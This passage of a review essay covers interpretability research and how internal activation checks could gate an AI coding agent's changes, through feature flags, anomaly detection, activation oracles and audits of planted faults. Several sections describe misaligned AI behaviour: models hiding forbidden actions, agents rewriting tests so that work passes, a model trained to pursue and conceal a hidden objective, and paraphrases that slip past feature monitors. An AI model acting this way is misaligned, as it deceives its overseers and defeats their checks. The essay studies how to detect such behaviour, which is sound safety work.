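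One question is whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network on one input. This problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve it efficiently for every network unless P equals NP. Finding a circuit that matches the network on all possible inputs is even harder. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal breaks a behaviour, or whose patching restores it, is also NP-hard. Keeping the network shallow does not, in general, make these problems easier.

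Adolfi and colleagues found that settling for approximate solutions, which often helps with hard problems, mostly doesn't help with these questions. They ruled out efficient methods guaranteed to come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, or arbitrarily close to it in proportion, as well as several kinds of method that are right only with high probability. These results concern the worst case. Trained networks might still have some structure that makes them easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it.

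Adolfi and colleagues define a weaker target that can be found efficiently, called a quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the output and includes at least one neuron known to be a breaking point, meaning that the circuit fails without it. One such search could remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neuron whose removal changed the output is a breaking point, and the circuit is whatever was left just before that removal. It may still contain many neurons that do nothing. The researchers think current methods find roughly this kind of circuit, which would explain why performance varies so much with the task and the settings of the analysis, and why the circuits often include superfluous parts.

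A researcher can test whether a short list of neurons back each other up by removing each combination of them and checking whether the model still produces the same output. For 20 neurons this takes at most about a million tests, which is feasible. Proving that no backup exists anywhere in the model is much harder.

For approving actions, the most important distinction is probably between a circuit that matches the model on one input and one that matches it on all inputs. A circuit can match the model on every prompt the researchers tried and fail on the next one. Circuits found by attribution patching may approximate the model well on familiar prompts, but they are not guaranteed to do so on unusual code changes, which are the ones reviewers worry about.

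### Neurons or learned features

Everything so far takes a circuit's units for granted, but a circuit can only be as readable as its units. Researchers moved from neurons to learned features because most neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Goodfire, an interpretability company, now argues that the move was largely a mistake.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* re-examines the evidence that convinced researchers, including Cammarata, of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer looked like a jumble. Cammarata blames the jumble on flaws in the model's design and on weak tools. In a version retrained with ordinary design improvements, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret.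 Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars instead of one for each kind, rather than the arbitrary mixtures that superposition would predict.

On this account, most of what still looks like a mixture of uses in a neuron comes from how the neuron developed during training. For example, a neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its uses are unrelated.

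Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which count each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. About 90 per cent of these had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that some of the change comes from the choice of thresholds. The figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and what is considered a single job.

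Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this view more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, building on work by Arora and Wu (2025) and others who had kept studying neurons. They removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each forward pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, and grouped its activations by role. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

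AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and put predicted activations in its place. Where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. New text written from the descriptions also activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

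This is a serious case, and stronger than the rough percentages in the essay. Some of the tests are easy for neurons to pass, though. The 95 per cent figure comes from comparison with random text, where a vague description such as "medical writing" would often be enough. Telling apart two passages on nearly the same subject would be a stronger test. Prediction error averaged over ordinary text may also hide damage to reasoning, because most words in most texts are easy to predict. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles, and their results are best for strong activations. A reviewer would want evidence that weak activations do nothing important.

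Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide evidence from outside the company in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, work done through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training on labeled examples. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on examples. Steering the models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods did, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Neurons are therefore a useful, low-effort starting point, but not the best available detector when labeled examples exist.

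Goodfire has also tested learned features on a task whose mechanism is fairly well understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes training a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model, drawing an attribution graph for this prompt, and comparing the graph with the 2023 findings.

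The graph found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study. But one of the most influential features promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, like an entry in a lookup table. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire concludes that the features give a somewhat less clean picture than the neurons. The company chose the features using a single prompt, and averaging over many might have removed some of the odd ones. It also scored each feature in isolation, which ignores how they work together. Even so, a graph of readable features can explain a computation less clearly than neurons do, and it still needs error nodes to cover what the features miss.

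Readable neurons would not be enough to find the right circuit. Nikankin and colleagues could explain most of the important arithmetic neurons in Llama but still found no procedure to follow. Readable neurons would, however, remove one source of doubt, because researchers would be studying the model itself rather than a second network trained to imitate it.

### Two research strategies

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from this record. Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding whole networks may be far better than it seemed. If neurons are already legible, researchers don't need to list hypothetical features and train ever more elaborate networks to extract them. They can do ordinary science on the network itself by looking at its neurons and circuits, watching data flow through them, and having large numbers of AI agents run experiments to test each explanation. Cammarata and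 colleagues report similar findings in models with trillions of parameters, so they don't expect size to be the obstacle. OpenAI also aims to read a complete circuit, but does so by training a new, weight-sparse network to be simple.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, shifted over the previous year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what the team calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now works on problems directly on the path to making advanced AI go well, chooses those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress by experiment. Under this approach, a method is judged by how well it works on a task, whether or not it reveals the model's true parts.

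Anthropic's team, which produced much of the work on attribution graphs, announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new work that describes what models do at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey cites OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra. Models have also misbehaved in ways that need explaining now, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

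Lindsey's argument would hold even if Cammarata is right about neurons, since a complete account of a large model could still arrive too late to help with the models in use today. It also sets a lower standard of proof, because a detector that reliably catches bad code changes is useful even if several other circuits could explain its success. It still matters which circuit is the right one when the detector goes off and someone has to work out why, or when the model does something new and the detector doesn't go off.

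## How a check on internal features could gate a code change

A gate holds an action until a check has finished. For the coding agent speeding up a login service, the obvious place for a gate is the merge command. By then the agent has read the instruction and files and written its change, but the change hasn't reached the live service.

OpenAI already gates code changes with a check that reads only text. Trębacz's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* describes a model that reviews every change to the company's internal code, and mentions that a company could also monitor activations before an agent acts. There are at least four ways to do that. In each, the check can hold the change, but a person should decide what happens to it.

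Storing every activation would take a lot of space. A hypothetical agent with 60 layers and a residual stream 6,000 numbers wide would produce about 14 gigabytes of activations over 20,000 tokens. A company can instead save the text and run it through the model again when it needs the activations, as *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) did with open models. Each design also needs activations from only some of the token positions.

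| Design | Where it reads | What it compares | Needs a located circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed features | The reasoning, the new code and the last token before a command | Each feature's activation with a threshold | No |
| Expected path | The facts that should matter and the tokens where the agent uses them | The route the decision took with the route it should take | Yes |
| Usual reason | Wherever the relevant mechanism runs | This decision with decisions on trusted changes | Not one that people can read |
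| Description in words | A few tokens that a reviewer chooses | The description with the code and the agent's own account | No |

### Flagging listed features

The company keeps a list of worrying features, such as deception, insecure code and bypassing authentication. It sets a threshold for each, high enough that past harmless changes rarely reached it. When the agent tries to merge a change, the check finds each feature's highest activation over the reasoning and the new code, and holds the change if any activation passes its threshold. The reviewer sees the feature's label and the tokens where it was active. A trained probe can replace a feature if the company has enough labelled examples.

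The choice of token affects what the check can catch. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* reads one probe at the last token of the prompt, just before the agent starts to write a tool call, and another on the agent's private reasoning. Both give a score before the agent can write a secret into the call. In the login case, a reading just before the edit could reveal only what the agent already had in mind, while one just before the merge command could also reveal a hole that the agent noticed while writing the code.

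Most companies can't read the activations of the agents they rent. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) gives the finished code to an open model and reads that model's activations instead. This method detects real vulnerabilities somewhat better than chance. Because the activations come from the second model, they can't show whether the agent's own activations contained any sign of the vulnerability.

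### Checking the expected path

A path check tests whether the right facts produced the decision. In the login example, the file that lets administrators revoke accounts should influence the line that sets how long a stored password result stays valid. Researchers would first have to locate the circuit that carries this influence across many similar changes and agree on which routes are acceptable. At the gate, the system would draw an attribution graph for the token that sets the time limit, say 3,600 seconds, and measure how much of the influence came by an acceptable route.

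Even without a circuit, a reviewer could test whether revocation matters to the agent by running the agent again on a version of the file in which nobody can revoke accounts. If revocation doesn't matter, the circuit might also show what the agent was relying on instead.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case where a model's answer came from the wrong source. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An attribution graph showed that features for "ends in 91", computed while Claude read the question, had outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

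Anyone reading the log could have spotted that mismatch. But if the tool had returned 491, the text would not have shown that Claude was mostly relying on its own answer. Similarly, an agent might correctly report "all tests passed" without having used the test results, and only a path check would reveal this.

Because a model can have several routes to the same decision, this design can raise false alarms as well as give false reassurance.

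### Asking whether the reason is the usual one

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not require people to understand the path. Paul Christiano proposed it in November 2022, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

Christiano describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show. In the training data, a diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. For a new input, the model again predicts a picture of the diamond, but because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures may be identical, but the model arrives at them differently. Similarly, an agent may predict that tests will pass because its code works or because it has rewritten the tests.

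Let *f* be a number that measures some property of the model's output. The method asks how much of

*f*(new input) − average of *f* on trusted inputs

comes from the mechanisms that make *f* vary on the trusted inputs. An ordinary anomaly detector flags inputs that look strange. This one should accept a strange input if the model handles it in the usual way.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent's verdict "safe to merge" on trusted changes has four possible causes:

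- It traced what the code does (95 per cent of verdicts).
- It recognised a standard pattern (4.2 per cent).
- It used a rare but sound method of testing (0.5 per cent).
- It hid a flaw it knew about (0.3 per cent).

The company only has to choose a number, ε, that it believes is larger than the share of bad causes, without anyone labelling the causes as good or bad. Here ε is 1 per cent, so any set of causes that covers at least 99 per cent of the trusted verdicts could be the complete set of good ones. For a new change, the method picks whichever of these sets explains the verdict least well. Tracing and pattern recognition together cover 99.2 per cent, so they form one such set. They explain nothing about a verdict that came from hiding a flaw, so the check flags it.

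The check also flags a verdict that came from the rare testing method. Lowering ε to 0.4 per cent would fix this, because any set that covered enough of the trusted verdicts would then have to include that method. But the company would have to be confident that fewer than 0.4 per cent of its trusted verdicts were bad. ARC also acknowledges that real mechanisms don't divide this neatly.

Good new ideas cause more serious false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a clever defence against a thief is also an unusual reason for the diamond to stay on camera. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's 2022 post, thought important cases would typically be like this. Christiano suggests using two measurements, such as a camera and a pressure plate, and looking for the point where their causes meet. A successful defence affects both by keeping the diamond safe, whereas a thief has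 to tamper with each separately. For code, the two measurements might be the test results and an independent security scan.

The proposal depends on finding an explanation of the model's normal behaviour that a computer can use, even if no person can read it. In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of such an explanation and thought that finding one might be impossible. Experimenters have therefore used simpler substitutes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the mechanistic methods it tested consistently beat methods that just look for unusual activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) concludes that such detectors may suit low-stakes uses but are not ready for high-stakes ones.

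Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test how far a set of trusted examples can account for the model's output, which avoids the need for an explanation. They report better detection of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model. Backdoors are convenient to test on because researchers know which outputs have an abnormal cause, but an agent's own bad reasons may be less distinct.

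### Asking for a description in words

A reviewer can ask questions about the activations instead of choosing features in advance. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. For the login change, the system would take the activations halfway up the agent's layers, at the tokens that set the time limit. It would add them to placeholder tokens in the trained copy's prompt. A question such as "Does the model think this code is secure?" would follow those tokens.

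The wording of a question can affect the oracle's answer. To find out whether a model believed it was being tested, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment", repeated the question with the two words swapped, and averaged the results. It did this with activations from three depths. A gate could do the same with "secure" and "insecure".

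Activation oracles often answer even when their confidence is low (*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, 2026), and they can fail to report a concept that is present (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026). Even a correct answer can mislead, because an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and answer from that (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026), in which case the check is only another review of the code.

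The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in the 491 case, doesn't need a question. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. The descriptions often include invented details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* used a 7-billion-parameter model to train one that started from false descriptions. After training, it rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal autoencoder (68 per cent of variance explained, compared with 70), but a grader judged 99.3 per cent of its claims implausible. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description is true.

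Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes running these autoencoders on every token of a long transcript as impractical, because they also generate hundreds of tokens about each activation. They seem better suited to investigating flagged code changes than to deciding which changes to flag.

### From a flag to a decision

The designs can be combined. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, sets out a research agenda for a system that would let experts question a model's decisions without knowing how neural networks work. The main example is a doctor who doubts a model's diagnosis, but the steps carry over to code:

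1. The reviewer asks why the agent kept password results for an hour.
2. A separate AI agent proposes explanations. Perhaps the coding agent overlooked revoked accounts, or perhaps it noticed them and accepted the risk.
3. It looks for the features or circuits behind this particular decision.
4. It tests the explanations on inputs that should distinguish them, such as a service where nobody can revoke an account.
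5. It reports the result in terms of accounts and passwords, not attention heads.
6. The reviewer decides whether anything is wrong and can ask for a correction.

An "investigator" model, similar to an activation oracle, helps read the activations. Barez would judge explanations by whether they help experts catch more errors, and counts an explanation as a failure if it makes people trust a wrong answer. This is a sensible standard for a gate because Trębacz reports that developers are already starting to rely on the automated reviewer's approval.

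The correction step is riskier. Barez proposes permanently changing the model's weights until the investigator no longer detects the faulty reasoning, then questioning the investigator again as part of verifying the fix. But the model may only have learned to produce activations that the investigator doesn't flag, so the verification would also need a method that wasn't used in the training. A gate can avoid this problem by rejecting the code change instead of correcting the model. Nobody has yet built the whole system that Barez proposes.

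### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms when harmful changes are rare. As an illustration, suppose that 10 of 100,000 proposed changes are harmful, and that a check catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

- harmful changes flagged: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- harmless changes flagged: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000
- share of flags that are right: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9 per cent

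If reviewers spent 20 minutes on each flag, they would need about 336 hours to find nine harmful changes. They would see about 111 false alarms for every real one, which would make it hard to stay attentive. If 1,000 of the changes were harmful instead of 10, about 48 per cent of the check's flags would be correct.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful changes through. Another option is to add a second check with the same error rates and hold only the changes that both flag. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes.

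| How the checks err | Harmful changes held | Harmless changes held | Share of holds that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two checks with independent errors | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Two checks that share a tenth of their false alarms | 8 to 9 | 100 | about 8% |
| Two checks that share half of their false alarms | 8 to 9 | 500 | under 2% |
| Two checks with identical errors | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

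In every row, each check alone wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless changes, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. The company has to run both on the same changes and count how often they are wrong together.

If the two checks make errors independently, holding a change when either one flags it would catch 9.9 of the 10 harmful changes and raise about 2,000 false alarms. If they make identical errors, adding the second check doesn't change the results.

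Checks that have a common source are likely to make the same errors. Trębacz points out that OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are part of the same model, so the writer may by default produce code that the reviewer fails to flag. Two probes on the same activations could both react to a comment about bypassing authentication. An internal check and a test that tries to log in with a revoked account have less in common, so they should share fewer errors.

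### What silence proves

In the example with one check, one harmful change remains among the roughly 99,000 that the check didn't flag. Before the check, one change in 10,000 was harmful, so an unflagged change is about ten times less likely to be harmful. But this depends on the 90 per cent catch rate. If the agent finds a kind of flaw that the check catches only 20 per cent of the time, eight harmful changes remain, or about one in 12,000. The absence of a flag is then very weak evidence that a change is safe, and nothing in the check's output would show that its catch rate had fallen.

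The meaning of a check that raises no flag also depends on its design. If the check monitors a list of features, the result means that none of them passed its threshold, but the model may represent the same idea in another way. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which a paraphrase changes the strongest features from ones about cultivating a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing one word with a synonym left roughly 16 of a sparse autoencoder's 20 strongest features unchanged on average, and rephrasing the whole sentence left roughly 12. They tested ordinary sentences, but renaming a variable or rewording a comment in code might have a similar effect.

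They also calculated that, in one layer of GPT-2, only two or three of the top 20 features are certain to survive any synonym swap in a defined set. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, whose next-token prediction changed after 21 per cent of the one-word swaps.

The absence of an alert from an anomaly detector means that the decision resembled decisions on trusted changes. If the trusted changes included harmful ones that nobody noticed, the detector may treat the mechanism behind them as normal.

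### What a proof could guarantee

A formal proof covers every input within its stated limits, including ones that nobody has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of a model's mechanism to shorten such proofs. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. The head attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

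There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's accuracy by running them all. Knowing the mechanism lets the proof treat many inputs together, but for anything the explanation leaves out, the proof has to assume the worst. These are average results across the 151 models:

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
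| Use the model's overall structure | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use more details of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |

The models were equally accurate in all three rows, but the guarantee became weaker. The main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger models is that small unexplained errors in different parts could, in the worst case, all add up in the same direction. This rarely happens in practice, but a proof has to rule it out, and with several parts the guaranteed accuracy can fall to nearly zero.

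Proof-based methods still work only on small models, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026). *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tried to build proofs automatically from learned features in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. It got useful bounds for single MLP layers but none for the whole model. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a three-edge circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark in a model the size of GPT-2 small, but only after rebuilding the model and replacing some attention heads with short programs. The guarantee covers 1,280 listed prompts.

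Even if such proofs worked for a coding agent, a bound on average accuracy would be the wrong kind of guarantee. An accuracy of 95.31 per cent allows 4,690 mistakes in 100,000 changes, and the example had only 10 harmful changes, so the bound could hold even if all 10 were missed. It might be more useful to prove a narrower property, such as that rewording a comment can never change whether the agent detects a revoked account. That would first require a definition of "detects" precise enough for a computer to check.

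## Controlled tests of internal checks on code, tool calls and planted faults

Before a company lets an internal check hold code changes, it needs to know how often the check misses a bad change and how often it stops a good one. Researchers can measure these error rates only on cases where they already know the right answer. They have used programs with known test results, recorded tasks with reference solutions, and models with faults deliberately trained into them. All of these differ from real approval decisions, mostly in ways that make the check look more accurate than it would be in practice.

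### Features for faulty code

In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. It was active on mistakes in several programming languages but not on typos in ordinary text (*Scaling Monosemanticity: Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*). When the researchers forced the feature to a high value on a correct program, Claude predicted an error message that the program would not produce. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on a program with a bug, Claude predicted the output as if the bug weren't there. The feature therefore affects how the model reads code, but these steering results don't show how many bugs it misses or how often it is active on sound code.

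Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured error rates for features of this kind in the small model Gemma 2 2B. They gave it short Python problems from a set of 1,000, each with three tests, and counted a program as correct if it passed all three. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. They used half of the problems to search all 26 layers for the sparse autoencoder feature that best separated problems Gemma would get wrong from those it would get right.

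They scored the features by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of faulty programs that the check flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The error feature had a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985, for an F1 of 0.821. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that it could serve as an alarm for developers. But Gemma solved only 29.9 per cent of the problems, so a check that flagged every single program would have a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824. If the pass rate was about the same on the problems used for testing, 1,000 programs would divide roughly like this:

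| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs | 690 | 11 |
| Correct programs | 292 | 7 |

The feature stops nearly every program, and the few that get through are barely more likely to be correct than the rest. A fairer measure is the AUC, the chance that a random faulty program scores higher than a random correct one. It was about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. A second feature, meant to recognise correct programs, had an F1 of 0.504, beating the 0.46 baseline of calling every program correct. Tahimic and Cheng still regard it as a failure because its F1 was low.

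They also tried to improve the programs by adding a feature's direction to the activations. This repaired 4.04 per cent of the faulty programs and broke 14.66 per cent of the correct ones. At Gemma's pass rate, that is about 28 repaired and 44 broken per thousand programs. Permanently removing the same direction from the model broke 83.6 per cent of the correct programs, compared with 19.0 per cent for an unrelated feature. Gemma then tended to write only comments or nothing, so the direction may be needed for writing code in general rather than for writing it correctly.

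This test is harder than checking finished code before approval because the check had to predict a mistake before the code was written, but it is easier in most other ways. The model is small, the problems are short, and seven in ten programs are faulty, whereas a company merging code from a good agent would be looking for rare flaws that its tests don't catch.

The Jacobian lens has produced more suggestive results, but they are individual examples, not error rates. Besides the bug that the lens revealed in code Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, where the lens's readout included "secretly" and "trick". For another model, trained to exploit the biases of the system that graded it, the readout included "reward" and "bias".

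A reviewer who saw "secretly" in the readout for a tidy-looking change would have good reason to read the change again. But the researchers could recognise the words that mattered because they knew what the models had been trained to do. A reviewer would also need to know how often "trick" appears when an honest agent is only saving memory in a clever way.

### Whether the next step needs a tool

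Agents act through tool calls, which are requests to run an outside program such as a web search or a payment system. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tested whether a model's activations just before each step can be used to predict whether the task needs a tool and how risky that tool is. Both work at the bank Barclays, where a wrong call might place a trade. They ran the test on two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, using recorded tasks from an NVIDIA dataset. For each step, they averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before the action, converted the averages into sparse autoencoder features, and trained a probe on 200 to 2,000 of those features.

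The probe that predicted whether a step needed a tool was right on 75.3 per cent of new steps with GPT-OSS and 71.4 per cent with Gemma. This is moderately better than always giving the same answer, which would have scored slightly above 50 per cent because about half of the steps needed a tool.

The probe for risk had higher accuracy, at 90.3 and 88.5 per cent. But always answering "low" would have scored 88.8 per cent in the GPT-OSS test, because 876 of the 987 tool calls were low-risk. The results for high-risk calls are more useful. Of the 69 high-risk calls, the probe identified 49 and rated 17 as low-risk. It also wrongly rated 20 safer calls as high-risk. A gate that relied on the probe would catch most high-risk calls but let about a quarter through as low-risk.

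The labels are also rough, because Tatsat and Shater assigned risk levels using keywords for kinds of tool. Sending a message counts as high-risk and a search as low-risk, whatever they contain. The probe therefore learned to predict which kind of tool the step calls for, not whether using it would do harm. For the login service, it might separate "run a command" from "read a file", but it could not separate a safe command from one that exposes revoked accounts.

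The most practical result is that the probe detected many missing tool calls, which are hard to spot in a log because they leave no entry. When GPT-OSS worked through the recorded tasks itself, it failed to call a tool on 34.2 per cent of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. However, on the test data, the probe also wrongly predicted that a tool was needed on 23 per cent of the steps that didn't need one.

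Tatsat and Shater then applied the probes, without retraining them, to a second collection of tasks, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The tool-need probe still agreed with the reference solutions most of the time, but the risk probe was right on fewer than half of the calls. In one stock-trading task it rated all five steps as high-risk, including a simple request for account information, so a reviewer would have had to approve every step.

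### Features or plain probes

Tatsat and Shater also trained probes directly on the activations, without converting them into features first. The percentages show how often each probe matched the reference label.

| | GPT-OSS, features | GPT-OSS, plain probe | Gemma, features | Gemma, plain probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool need | 75.3% | 81.8% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| Tool risk | 90.3% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 96.3% |
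| Tool need, second collection | 87.6% | 84.7% | 77.7% | 81.9% |
| Tool risk, second collection | 46.6% | 52.2% | 43.7% | 52.9% |

The plain probes did better than the feature-based probes in seven of the eight comparisons and raised far fewer false alarms. On GPT-OSS, the plain probe wrongly rated 18 of 830 low-risk calls as medium or high risk, compared with 58 of 876 for the feature-based probe.

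Tatsat and Shater still prefer features for banking, because an auditor can see which ones caused a warning. How much this helps depends on the features. Some of the strongest risk features in Gemma responded to usernames, passwords and logins, which a reviewer could make sense of. The strongest tool-need features in GPT-OSS had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which describe the subject of the conversation more than any reason for using a tool. Deleting the ten strongest features reversed the GPT-OSS probe's prediction on four of ten test steps, which confirms that the probe uses them but doesn't show whether the model does.

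Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported a similar result in 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training prompts. Probes built on sparse autoencoders did worse than plain linear probes, which worked very well and needed little compute. Partly because of this, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although its members disagreed about how much weight to give this one task.

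Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, a company's account of detecting personal data, objects that such comparisons mostly use clean labels and test data that closely resemble the training data. Features might be more reliable in messier conditions. The objection is reasonable for many benchmarks but applies less to DeepMind's test, which was designed around unfamiliar data. A sensible gate would probably use a plain probe to decide which changes to hold, then show the reviewer the features.

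### Invented actions on live websites

Recorded tasks leave out much of what makes agents hard to study, which is that each action changes what the agent sees next. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites. At each step the model had to choose from a list of the actions available on the page. In 32.6 per cent of 2,071 actions, it chose something that wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a used Tesla, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have.

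A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these invented actions with an AUC of 0.80, before the model wrote anything. Adding a similar probe's direction to the activations just as the model began to name the page element corrected up to 85 per cent of the invented actions but spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones. At those rates, the intervention would correct about 28 of every 100 actions and spoil about 5, a much better ratio than Tahimic and Cheng got with code.

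Then the researchers changed how the prompt listed the actions, from JSON to a plain numbered list. The probe became much less accurate, and steering lost much of its effect. The direction evidently reflected the format as well as the mistake. Companies often change their agents' prompts, so a gate would need retesting after each change. Features from a ready-made sparse autoencoder didn't help either, because most of those that differed between valid and invented actions promoted unrelated words.

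Aghzal and colleagues also looked for a circuit but didn't find a compact one. Strengthening or weakening the most promising attention heads and MLP layers corrected at most 8.9 per cent of the invented actions. The source of the information also varied, since in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its own history when the researchers corrupted the list. The researchers had difficulty making matched prompts for activation patching, because removing the correct action from a page led to an invented one only 38 per cent of the time, and the two runs then diverged.

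A gate would not need a probe to catch this fault, because ordinary software can compare the chosen action with the list. The same comparison makes the fault a good test case, since it gave the researchers thousands of labels they could be certain of, from a realistic setting. They could predict the mistake but could not explain it.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

For some faults, such as an agent pursuing a goal it doesn't admit to, no program can check the answer, so researchers train a fault into a model and challenge others to find it. In the best-known case, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective. They first trained it on documents about an invented study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The biases included favoring chocolate in recipes and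 disfavoring advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed. This is good evidence that access to weights and training data helps, but weaker evidence that reading activations does, because the successful teams could also read the documents that had planted the fault.

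Human teams can play this game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. A single agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were important. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

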